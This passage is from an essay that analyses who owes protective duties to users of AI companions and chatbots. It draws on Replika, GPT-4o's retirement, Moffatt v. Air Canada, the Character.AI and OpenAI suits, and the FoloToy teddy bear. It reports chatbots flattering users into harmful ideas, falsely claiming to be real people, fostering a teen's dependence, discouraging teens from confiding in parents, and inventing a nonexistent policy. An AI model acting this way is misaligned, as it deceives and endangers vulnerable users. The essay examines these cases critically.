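Luka had a better excuse than OpenAI for acting quickly, because it was under a regulator's order. Lange accepts that companies may change a system to comply with the law or protect minors, provided that this is their real reason. But the order concerned Italians' data and children's access to sexual content, so it doesn't explain why adults outside Italy lost the feature without warning. Luka may have doubted that it could reliably tell adults from children. That would be a good reason to remove the feature everywhere, but not to do so without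 telling users.

The way Luka restored the feature fits Lange's account of good faith well. Lange thinks a company has a lot of freedom in what it offers new users but much less in what it imposes on people who signed up for something else. Luka drew roughly this distinction by giving the choice only to users who had joined before 1 February. OpenAI could have done the same by closing GPT-4o to new users and keeping it for existing ones, whose numbers would have fallen over time.

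### Ending a reliance that seems harmful

OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's retirement to product consolidation and improved customisation. It could instead have concluded that people's attachment to the model was bad for them, and there were some grounds for concern. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Eom and colleagues' interviewees described companions as "yes men", and one who generally favoured AI called the experience addictive for many people.

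The duties Lange describes conflict here. Care requires a company to look for and act on harms that users can't see for themselves, but good faith forbids it to remake the system according to its own view of what is good for them, even if that view is correct. He imagines a company that makes its assistant disagree with people more often because it thinks they need it. Lange objects even though the company expects to lose money by the change and announces it in advance, because people who signed up for an assistant didn't sign up for the company's vision of the good life. He would require a special justification for such a change and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

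The two duties are easier to reconcile if we ask what the harm is. If a chatbot is telling a man with delusions that his neighbours really are spying on him, the company must stop it at once, whatever he would prefer. He can't be expected to notice the problem, and his neighbours may be in danger too. It is much less clear that a company should intervene because a woman talks to GPT-4o every evening and would miss it. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that fell short of showing either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. People can rely on something too much without being addicted to it, but the review makes it hard for a company to claim it knows that her habit is a disorder.

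The company's incentives are another reason for caution. A company has a motive to find people's attachment to an old model unhealthy if it wants to save money on the model, or harmless if it earns money from the attachment. Lange would have independent reviewers examine such judgements, which seems essential in both cases.

The rule about ceasing a conflicted activity also doesn't require the company to shut the product down. The conflict lies in training the assistant to keep people engaged, and the company can stop that training while the assistant keeps running. Closing the service overnight would protect users from the company's future influence, but it would also do to them what Luka did to Replika's users. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists both the lack of a natural end to the relationship and its vulnerability to the product's withdrawal, so a company that has kept people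 attached for years can't remedy the first harm by suddenly causing the second.

How a company makes a protective change also matters. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees said that when ChatGPT's safety system took over a conversation, the tone changed, a badge appeared on the screen, and it felt "like a punishment" for having a feeling. Another preferred Google's Gemini, which displayed a fixed disclaimer and otherwise carried on as before. A disclaimer might be enough for someone who is merely sad, but not for the man with delusions.

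For most users, a gradual and partly voluntary change seems best, as it did for the man in the nursing home. OpenAI could have offered GPT-4o users a few months with both models and help adjusting the new one. Ru predicts that people are more likely to accept a changed companion as the same one if they took part in changing it, though nobody has tested this directly. Some users would still have preferred GPT-4o after those months. OpenAI could then have retired it because of the cost, but it would have had less reason to tell them that this was for their own good.

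## Air Canada's chatbot: can an AI system itself bear protective duties?

Users of Replika and GPT-4o blamed the companies that had changed the systems. But in a small dispute over a plane ticket, Air Canada seemed to suggest that its chatbot could itself be to blame.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, and applied for the discount within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading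 words", but Air Canada wouldn't refund the difference.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he described as "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his, though people often attribute them to the airline. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes a news report that makes this mistake.

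Rivers held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a page or a chatbot, and customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

### What a small-claims ruling settles

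The ruling settled little beyond who had to pay Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal has heard small claims of up to C$5,000 since 2017. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from documents. The Provincial Court of British Columbia explains that a judge can take a claim away from the tribunal if it is important enough for a court to set a precedent.

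In a discussion among lawyers, Steve Hedley called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem "only rather superficially". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, replied by asking what the airline's contract terms were and whether they would survive scrutiny if used against a consumer. Rivers didn't have to decide these questions, because Air Canada never gave him the terms. Lawyers who write for companies have still taken the case seriously. Business Law Today acknowledges that it isn't a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do.

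The case is even less help in deciding whether an AI system could have duties of its own. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers regarded it as part of the website. The chatbot may only have matched questions to prepared answers. Proving that it was a separate agent would not have helped the airline much anyway. Moffatt had also telephoned Air Canada and asked an employee about the fare. If that employee had given the wrong deadline, the airline would normally still have been liable, even though employees are separate people with duties of their own.

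### Acting, owing and answering

The case mixes three questions that can have different answers: whether a system can do what a duty requires, whether it can owe the duty, and whether anyone can hold it to account. A guide dog keeps its owner out of traffic as reliably as most people would, but it doesn't wrong him if it chases a squirrel. A babysitter who falls asleep and then leaves the country has broken a duty she owed, though nobody may be able to hold her to account. An employer who has to pay for a delivery driver's crash is held to account for a duty that the driver broke.

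Air Canada's chatbot failed to do what a duty of care would require, but the airline could easily correct that. The corrected chatbot might give every customer the right deadline without owing them anything, just as an accurate printed timetable owes nothing to its readers. An assistant that reminds an elderly man to take his pills protects him, but whether he has a claim on the assistant, as well as on its provider, depends on what it takes to owe a duty.

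### Reasons, control and answerability

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three conditions for responsibility. An agent must be able to judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to judge them, and control which option it takes. List also borrows Philip Pettit's word "conversable" for agents whom we can challenge with reasons and who can give reasons back. The conditions for responsibility are also conditions for bearing duties, because an agent that could never be responsible for breaking a duty can hardly owe it.

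AI systems do fairly well at handling reasons. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) notes that leading models can already read laws in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. It cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, which correctly refused 85 to 99% of requests that broke its rules but also failed to comply with 15 to 29% of those that didn't. Newer models are much better at reasoning, so the main doubt is whether handling reasons well is the same as grasping them. A system doesn't seem to need to care about the people who depend on it in order to owe them a duty, though some people will disagree. A surgeon who feels nothing for her patients owes them as much as a kind one does.

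Control is harder to assess. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) contrasts a premeditated crime with harm caused by a sleepwalker. A judge asks whether the defendant's own beliefs and aims made the difference to what he did, not whether he could defy the laws of physics, and List thinks we should ask the same about a machine. On his view, an AI system has free will if it pursues goals, has real alternatives and controls which one it takes. He thinks we can test this by asking whether describing the system in those terms explains its behaviour well. He leaves open whether any current system qualifies, though he mentions a 2025 paper by Martela arguing that agents built on language models do.

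The provider's power over the system seems to count against this. Lange attributes a chatbot's personality to its provider's engineering decisions rather than to the chatbot. In his earlier paper, List compares an AI system to a grown-up child, whose parents made her who she is but aren't normally responsible for what she does. The comparison is limited, since parents can't rewrite an adult child overnight. But an agent can still have control over what it does now even if someone could change it later. For example, a soldier is responsible for what he does this week even if the enemy may brainwash him next week.

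Protective duties are hard to assign to an AI system because they last. A lifeguard has to keep watching, and the woman in the mountain hut has to feed the baby again in four hours. A system that its provider may replace on Tuesday can control what it does on Monday, but it cannot undertake to look after anyone through Friday. A lifeguard may lose her job too, but an AI system can be replaced by one that has the same name and treats the people who depend on it differently.

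Current systems do worst on answerability. If you ask a chatbot why it gave you the wrong deadline, it will usually apologise and explain, but its explanation may be no more reliable than its original answer. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that in April 2025 a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, told a developer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. People also make up explanations, but unlike chatbots they usually have something to lose if we find out.

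List discusses a proposal to fit AI systems with something like a flight recorder, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision after an accident. This would be useful, but the investigators, not the system, would be giving the account. He also suggests backing a system with assets or insurance, so that it could pay compensation. That would help the victim, but being able to pay doesn't make a system answerable, any more than being able to give refunds makes a vending machine answerable to its customers.

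### Companies and other minds unlike ours

Some writers conclude that only people and organisations have duties. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large companies, for anyone to persuade or deter them. It concludes that any office that uses AI should assign all responsibility to its human members. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, similarly says that when we criticise an algorithm, we are criticising "the Rabbi, not the Golem". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay servant that a rabbi brings to life.

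The practical case for this view is strong, because we assign duties partly to influence behaviour, and a fine can influence Air Canada. But the framework's further claim that we can "never" rationally treat digital systems as moral or legal agents goes too far. Their impermanence and dependence on a company result from how companies currently run them, and someone could run them differently.

The best argument on the other side comes from companies. A company has no feelings and no single mind, but most people think it can owe duties to its customers. List shows why this matters with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.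 It arises when something we don't treat as a responsible agent does what a person would be responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. Treating the company as responsible would have filled the gap. A self-driving car could leave a similar gap if it ran someone over even though its makers and operators had all been careful.

List accepts that wanting somebody to blame doesn't make something a proper target of blame, since otherwise we could blame hurricanes. He thinks a company is a proper target because it has procedures, such as review by an ethics committee, for judging what it may do and acting on that judgement. He regards companies as a kind of AI system with social rather than electronic hardware. If companies can owe duties, he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't.

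An obvious objection is that a company's people do its reasoning. When Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, the airline could admit the mistake because an employee read the email and understood it. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation responds to reasons, as long as it does. We may eventually be able to test this. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors, and warns against assuming that we could hold it responsible in the same way as a company of people. If customers could still persuade such a company to reverse a bad decision when it had hardly any human staff, List's reply would look right. Until then, companies are a good precedent for assigning duties to something that has no feelings, but a weaker one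 if it also has no people in it.

John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism" argues that we should judge machines by how they behave, as we do other people, whose minds we can't look inside. But his theory is about whom we owe moral consideration, so it doesn't show that a machine can have duties. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) distinguishes being owed moral consideration from being able to make moral choices, and discusses Danaher only under the first. A newborn has a claim to care but doesn't owe care to anyone. A robot that resembled a newborn in the relevant respects would likewise have claims on us but no duties.

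Someone could extend the theory by arguing that a system has a carer's duties if it reliably behaves like a dutiful carer. The guide dog seems to be a counterexample. A behaviourist can fairly answer that the dog doesn't behave like a dutiful person in every respect, because it can't discuss its mistakes or recognise an unfamiliar duty, but this answer relies again on the conditions about reasons and answerability. The relevant behaviour would also have to include what the system does when nobody is checking, which a few months of pleasant conversation can't reveal.

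### Legal duties without rights

Lawmakers can give AI systems legal duties before philosophers agree on whether those systems are moral agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) separates legal from moral agency, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose only legal agency. They want the law to treat capable AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but needn't have rights.

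O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an entity can have rights without duties, or duties without rights. Small children and people in comas have legal rights but few or no duties, because they can't adjust their conduct to other people's rights. An AI agent might have duties but no rights. We should blame the stabber for a stabbing, not the knife. But if the knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

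Many legal duties depend on what someone intended or knew, and critics say that AI systems have no mental states. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention is largely a disposition to pursue an end and avoid whatever would frustrate it, which a system could have without any inner experience. List quotes an anonymous reviewer who says that negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard. A system might therefore fall short of that standard even if moral reasons meant nothing to it.

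Duties without legal personality would be unusual but perhaps not unique. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a model in Spanish entities that aren't legal persons. The best-known precedent is a terrible one, the law that gave enslaved people duties and no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this precedent and firmly reject it as a model for their proposal. They leave open whether AI systems could have interests that deserve protection. Kittay objects to the idea that the enslaved servant Jim must care for his dying master, because an unjust arrangement forced him into that role. If AI systems do have such interests, the same objection might apply to them.

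The proposal also requires protection only where the law does. An AI agent that paid an elderly man's bills would have a duty not to defraud him, but might have no duty to stop him from losing the ability to manage his own money. Even supporters of law-following AI are cautious about it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and 30 colleagues, 2026) calls it only a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

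### A promise that binds nobody in the conversation

Suppose a woman tells a companion chatbot about her divorce, and it replies that it will be there for her. The following week, it remembers the conversation and asks how she is. Then an update changes its personality, and it stops asking. A human friend who did this would have let her down, and she could tell him so. Lange uses the term "normative hollowing" for cases like the chatbot's, where a conversation creates the appearance of a commitment but nobody in it has the obligation that should follow. Lange objects to companies inviting the trust people place in a friend while keeping the power to change the chatbot.

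Lange thinks the provider is on the other side of such a conversation, but in the wrong place, whereas the common complaint is that nobody is there. He therefore claims that the commitment would be hollow even if the system performed care flawlessly.

This seems too strong. If a nurse promises to look in on a patient tomorrow and the hospital then transfers the nurse, she still made a commitment, even though she can't keep it. An AI system that met the conditions for owing duties would be in a similar position, so someone in the conversation would have an obligation, though an insecure one. Lange allows that a sufficiently independent system would escape his objection, and says he is writing about systems that can't resist their providers. But we may not want companions that can resist. OpenAI could reverse GPT-4o's flattery within days partly because the model couldn't resist the change.

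It is usually better to treat the commitment as the company's. Rivers did roughly this when he made Air Canada pay for what its chatbot had written. This works well for refunds because an airline can pay them. The provider of a companion chatbot can pay compensation and keep the chatbot running, but it can't be the friend the woman thought she had.

### Could companies shed their own duties?

The airline's argument illustrates the main worry about giving duties to AI systems, which is that a company might name an AI agent as the responsible party, give it no money, and tell injured customers to complain to it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) compares this to limited liability, which already lets people put a company between themselves and the harm they cause. Courts can hold the people behind a company liable in cases of fraud or injustice, but letting AI systems serve as a similar shield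 would make the problem worse.

Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself in a civil case by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously, the law firm Baker Botts explains. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence, so the law is mainly a precaution. Business groups feared that judges would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system's role. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Companies can therefore still blame each other, which matters when one trains a model and another sells it.

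O'Keefe and colleagues deny that giving AI agents duties would excuse anyone else, since they would also require developers and users to ensure that their agents follow the law. They see a greater danger in leaving the agents without duties. If a bank replaces a human adviser, who must obey the law, with an AI agent that has no legal duties, its customers lose a protection. Lange's example of the financial adviser supports the idea that an AI agent and its developers or users can all have duties, since the adviser's own obligations to the client don't reduce his firm's.

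This seems logically right. Goodin's parent, too, kept some duties after hiring a babysitter. But giving the agent a duty could still weaken the company's duty in practice. A jury might blame the company less if it heard that the agent had broken its own duty, and customers might give up after a week of arguing with a chatbot. Assigning duties to both avoids this problem only if the company has to answer for the agent's failures as well as its own.

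List suggests that regulators could allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were fit to bear responsibility, or if human representatives took on all of it. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and also has doubts about transferring responsibility to humans. List also suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm the system does, even if nobody was at fault. This seems the most practical option, because a court could compensate the victim without deciding what kind of thing the system is.

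Strict liability mostly compensates people after they are harmed, but a protective duty also requires noticing trouble in time. If the elderly man stops taking his pills, the assistant may be the only thing in the house that can detect it. The provider's duty therefore has to include building an assistant that detects such trouble and alerts a person who can help, within whatever limits the man has agreed to.

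## The Character.AI lawsuits: dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and application builders

One company may train an AI model, another may build an app on it, and a third may offer the app to the public. If a user is harmed, each company can say that preventing it was another's job. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, was one of the first to raise this problem in court. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google.

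No court decided whether her account was true. The account appears in detail in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law could then give her a remedy.

### What Garcia alleged

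Sewell was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots, called Characters, imitate fictional people, celebrities and professionals. Garcia alleged that they stammer, appear to type, and often insist they are real people when asked. Sewell talked to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist, but he talked mostly to characters from Game of Thrones. One of these characters told him it loved him, and asked him to be faithful and not to encourage other women. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without it.

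According to Garcia, he spent more time alone in his bedroom, gave up basketball and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist didn't know about Character.AI and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few more affectionate messages with the character, and died by suicide.

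Garcia's case against Google drew on the app's origins. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on an earlier model, LaMDA, which they wanted to release in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start Character Technologies. Google later supplied the company with specialised computing. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, the two companies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google licensed the model and rehired both men. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to get round Google's safety rules. Futurism reports that Google replied that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it hadn't designed the app or any component of it.

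### When the law imposes a duty of care

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must show that the company was careless and that it owed the injured person a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harming them. American courts are reluctant to impose this duty on people who merely fail to help. In most states, the passer-by at the river could legally walk on, even though we would think badly of him.

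The law makes exceptions. A special relationship can create a duty to protect someone, as when a hospital or prison has custody of a person who can't go elsewhere for help. So can an undertaking, in which someone promises to help, or starts helping, and another person relies on it. A lifeguard, for example, has undertaken to watch the pool. Even a passer-by who begins a rescue must take reasonable care, partly because other people may stop looking for help once they see him helping. Someone who creates a danger usually has to guard against it, even if he doesn't know the people it threatens.

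The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. In Florida, people normally have no duty to prevent someone else's suicide, but they can take one on by assuming custody and control of the person. Garcia conceded that nobody at the company had physical custody of her son. Her lawyers relied instead on the company's control over the app, which they said targeted minors, but Judge Anne Conway found that they had cited no authority for basing a duty on that control. She quoted a Florida case that based a hospital's duty on the patient's confinement and the hospital's ability to watch and restrain him.

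Conway accepted another argument, based on the duty Florida law imposes on anyone whose activity foreseeably creates a "zone of risk" for others and who can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew about the app's dangers and released it anyway. If so, they had a duty to lessen the risk or make sure that others took sufficient precautions.

This reasoning gives Goodin less support than one might expect. The duty Conway recognised is owed to everyone the app might endanger, much like the natural duty not to injure people. Sewell's dependence is part of the harm the company should have foreseen, but it isn't the source of the duty. The ruling doesn't much support strict voluntarism either, because the company chose to release an app but never agreed to protect anybody. The closest comparison is the motorcyclist, who must remedy the injury because he caused it.

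The distinction matters most for users whose troubles began outside the app. A company might meet a duty to reduce risk by designing its app better and warning people about it. A duty based on a special relationship could also require the company to look after a particular boy who was getting worse, even if the app had nothing to do with his decline. It is unclear from Conway's ruling whether Character Technologies owed anyone this second duty.

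### The claims that survived

Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct Garcia complained of was directed at Sewell while Garcia wasn't there.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment, which protects speech, barred the whole case. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they are. (She added in a footnote that the chatbot isn't a person and has no constitutional rights of its own.)

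The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. This matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Courts don't usually regard words and ideas as products, so Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia could bring product liability claims over the lack of age checks, the missing controls on indecent material and the characters' human mannerisms, such as appearing to type, but not over what the characters said. This distinction is difficult to maintain when the purpose of the design is to make people believe the words.

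Garcia could pursue Google on two theories. The first was that Google had made a component of the app. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and supplied computing without which the app couldn't exist. Conway said it wouldn't be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had published. The second theory was that Google had knowingly given substantial help to a wrongdoer. Garcia alleged that Google's own researchers had warned about LaMDA's dangers. Conway thought that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies, unlike Twitter, which in an earlier Supreme Court case had offered terrorists only what it offered everybody.

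These rulings may not apply to many developers besides Google. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes how Character.AI grew out of Google and then partly returned to it. Most developers don't rehire the founders of companies that use their models. A developer that sells the same access to thousands of customers could argue that its position is closer to Twitter's.

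The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and Garcia replied that the company was merely their instrument. Conway gave her 90 days to look for evidence of this. One founder was again asking to be dismissed from the case in August 2025, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

The parties agreed to settle before trial, so no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning about duty. On 7 January 2026 they told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle", Dawn reports. It covered the company, the founders and Google, and according to ABC17 News the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Garcia's case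 but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The parties didn't disclose the terms, so the public doesn't know how the defendants divided the cost.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI both trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs ChatGPT, so it can't say that another company built the product. When Adam Raine's family sued after he died by suicide at 16, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claims that Raine had broken the terms of use and worked around the safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of support more than 100 times. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the family's lawyer as saying that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

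If Raine did disguise his intentions, it would be harder to blame the company for particular replies. But a teenager in despair is the sort of person who might do this, and a company can't make him responsible for his own protection by putting a rule in its terms. The hundred referrals also count somewhat against OpenAI, because if ChatGPT kept detecting a danger, there was a strong case for doing something other than repeating the same advice. After the family sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts to parents when a teenager may be in distress.

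The family of Zane Shamblin makes a similar point about knowledge, alleging that OpenAI accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT went on validating them, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). OpenAI has a better argument about people it never dealt with. In September 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argued it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. In another case, according to Daily Journal, a federal judge observed that the risks a company knows about may be different for self-harm and for harm to others, and he thought this mattered for failure-to-warn claims.

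In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve of the private cases (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and many identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependency. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

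OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has safeguards for teenagers, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). A low average doesn't rule out heavy dependence among a few teenagers. None of these courts has yet decided whether the states are right.

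The states' main argument has an advantage over Garcia's, because they have to show that OpenAI misled consumers, not that it stood in a special relationship to a particular child. But a rule against misleading consumers protects them less than a duty of care would, since a company could comply by promising less and changing nothing else.

### The teddy bear that lost its model

FoloToy, a Singapore-based toy maker, sold a talking teddy bear called Kumma that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 researchers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published their tests of the bear in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Kumma had talked in depth about sex and explained how to find and light matches (OPB, *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, 2025). OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, and FoloToy took its toys off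 sale.

OpenAI told Fox Business that every developer who uses its models must follow its rules for protecting minors, and that "we monitor and enforce them" (*Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*). But it suspended FoloToy only after outsiders had published what they found by talking to FoloToy's AI teddy bear.

The toys were back on sale before the end of the month. Futurism found that the web portal where customers choose the bear's model was by then offering two of OpenAI's newer models, so the suspension seemed to be over. FoloToy says that it added safeguards users can't change, and that PIRG found the bear "better behaved" when it tested it again. It also says its toys don't rely on any single language model. If so, a developer that cuts off a careless toy maker may only send it to a competitor. Letting parents choose the model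 doesn't solve this, because few of them can tell which one is safest for a four-year-old.

### Five ways to divide the responsibility

These cases suggest dividing responsibility according to who caused the dependence, who can see the danger, who can act, who profits, or who made promises to the user. These criteria often identify different companies.

If responsibility follows causation, it falls mainly on whoever designed the product to win people's affection. But this test has the same "too many parents" problem as causal theories of parenthood, since the app stores that carried Character.AI also contributed to Sewell's attachment. Conway limited who could be responsible by asking, among other things, whether Google had tailored its help to this one company. That probably excludes the app stores, but it might also exclude a developer that sells one flattering model to ten thousand apps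 and so causes far more dependence than Google did.

In Garcia's account, nobody could see the whole danger. The parents saw their son withdrawing, the therapist saw his anxiety, and the company had the conversations. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company with such a record is well placed to notice trouble, but if it were responsible only for what it knew, it would have a reason not to look. We can't require companies to keep everything, because deleting conversations protects users' privacy. A better standard would be what a company could have noticed by reasonable means, such as software that checks each conversation for danger as it happens and then discards it.

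Someone who knows about a danger may be unable to do much about it, and someone who could act may not know about it. Sewell's parents could take away his phone, but they didn't know what they were protecting him from. OpenAI could stop its model from answering children through FoloToy's bear, but FoloToy was better placed to warn the parents who had bought one. Conway's requirement that a defendant be able to control the risk is sensible, as long as partial control counts.

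Garcia also claimed that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves with Sewell's subscription fees and personal data. Conway thought that access to models trained on users' data would be too indirect a benefit to Google to support the claim, but she allowed the claim that Google had received Sewell's data itself. Profit is a good reason to make a company pay for protection but a poor guide to who should provide it, since an investor who has never seen the app cannot help a suicidal boy in the middle of the night.

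A voluntarist would look for promises, which are central to the states' suits. Garcia's deception claim rests on something similar, characters' statements that they were real people. But a developer whose model runs inside another company's product may never have said anything to the people who use it. Promises should be able to add to a company's duties, but a company that makes none should still have its other duties.

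The bear shows that these rules can assign responsibility to different companies. FoloToy made a toy that children might grow fond of and sold it to their parents. OpenAI didn't design the toy or choose its customers, but it could withdraw the model within days and had told the public that it monitored developers. If we used only one rule, one of them could probably escape responsibility. The conflict is less serious if the rules settle different matters. Each job should go to the company that can see the danger and act on it. A company that caused the dependence should have to spend more on its job, just as you would owe the violinist more if you had ruined his kidneys. Profit can then help decide who pays when the company with the job can't afford it.

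### A grief-support app on another company's model

Suppose a firm of twelve people makes an app for the bereaved. The app uses a large developer's model, remembers what people tell it and asks them every evening how they are. A hospice offers the app free to the families of patients who have died. Walter, who is 74, starts using it in March after his wife's death. By June he is writing as though she were answering, and the chatbot replies as if it were her. In July he stops going to his daughter's for Sunday lunch. The developer plans to retire the model in September.

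Something like this may already have happened. Tech Justice Law (2026), which has sued OpenAI on behalf of Mariah Hill, alleges that ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a dead loved one and that she developed psychosis.

The small firm did most to cause Walter's reliance. It also has his conversations since March, whereas the developer may see only separate requests and not know that they come from one man. The hospice makes no money from the app, but it recommended the app to him, promised him support, and employs a nurse who can knock on his door. Only the developer can keep the old model running. A reasonable division of the work would look like this:

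| Duty | Model developer | Application builder | Hospice, as deployer | Back-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests whether the model encourages delusions or mishandles suicidal users, and gives the builder the results | Tests the finished app in conversations lasting weeks, with advice from grief counsellors | Asks for both sets of results and tries the app with a few volunteers | If the builder hasn't tested the app, the developer withholds the model and the hospice doesn't offer the app |
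| Monitoring | Looks for signs that an app is misusing the model | Looks for users who are getting worse, within limits they have agreed to | Asks families about the app in its regular calls | If the builder stops monitoring, the developer runs basic checks and the hospice calls more often |
| Crisis response | Trains the model to point people to urgent help whatever the app's instructions | Alerts the hospice's nurse at once | Telephones or visits | If no nurse responds, the builder's staff contact emergency services, and the daughter if Walter has agreed |
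| Notice of changes | Gives the builder several months' notice and keeps the old model available meanwhile | Tells users in plain words and lets them try the new version | Calls those who rely on the app most | If the builder has gone bankrupt, the hospice tells families, and the developer delays until it has |

The builder is responsible for most of the testing and monitoring because it knows both the product and its users. It may not be able to afford this, but the developer earns a fee on every message Walter sends and could return part of it to pay for the checks. The three organisations can settle this by contract, but Walter isn't a party to those contracts, so they shouldn't determine whether he has a claim if all three fail him. A court could let him recover damages from any organisation that neglected its part and leave the three to divide the cost among themselves.

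Back-up duties, which Goodin also relied on, work only if somebody notices that the first party has failed. Bathers can see that a lifeguard is missing, but a developer can't see that the builder's only safety engineer has resigned. The builder should therefore have to send the developer and deployer regular reports, and they should treat a missing report as a reason to step in. Nobody had arranged such a back-up for Kumma, and the parents who bought one were lucky that a consumer group was testing toys.

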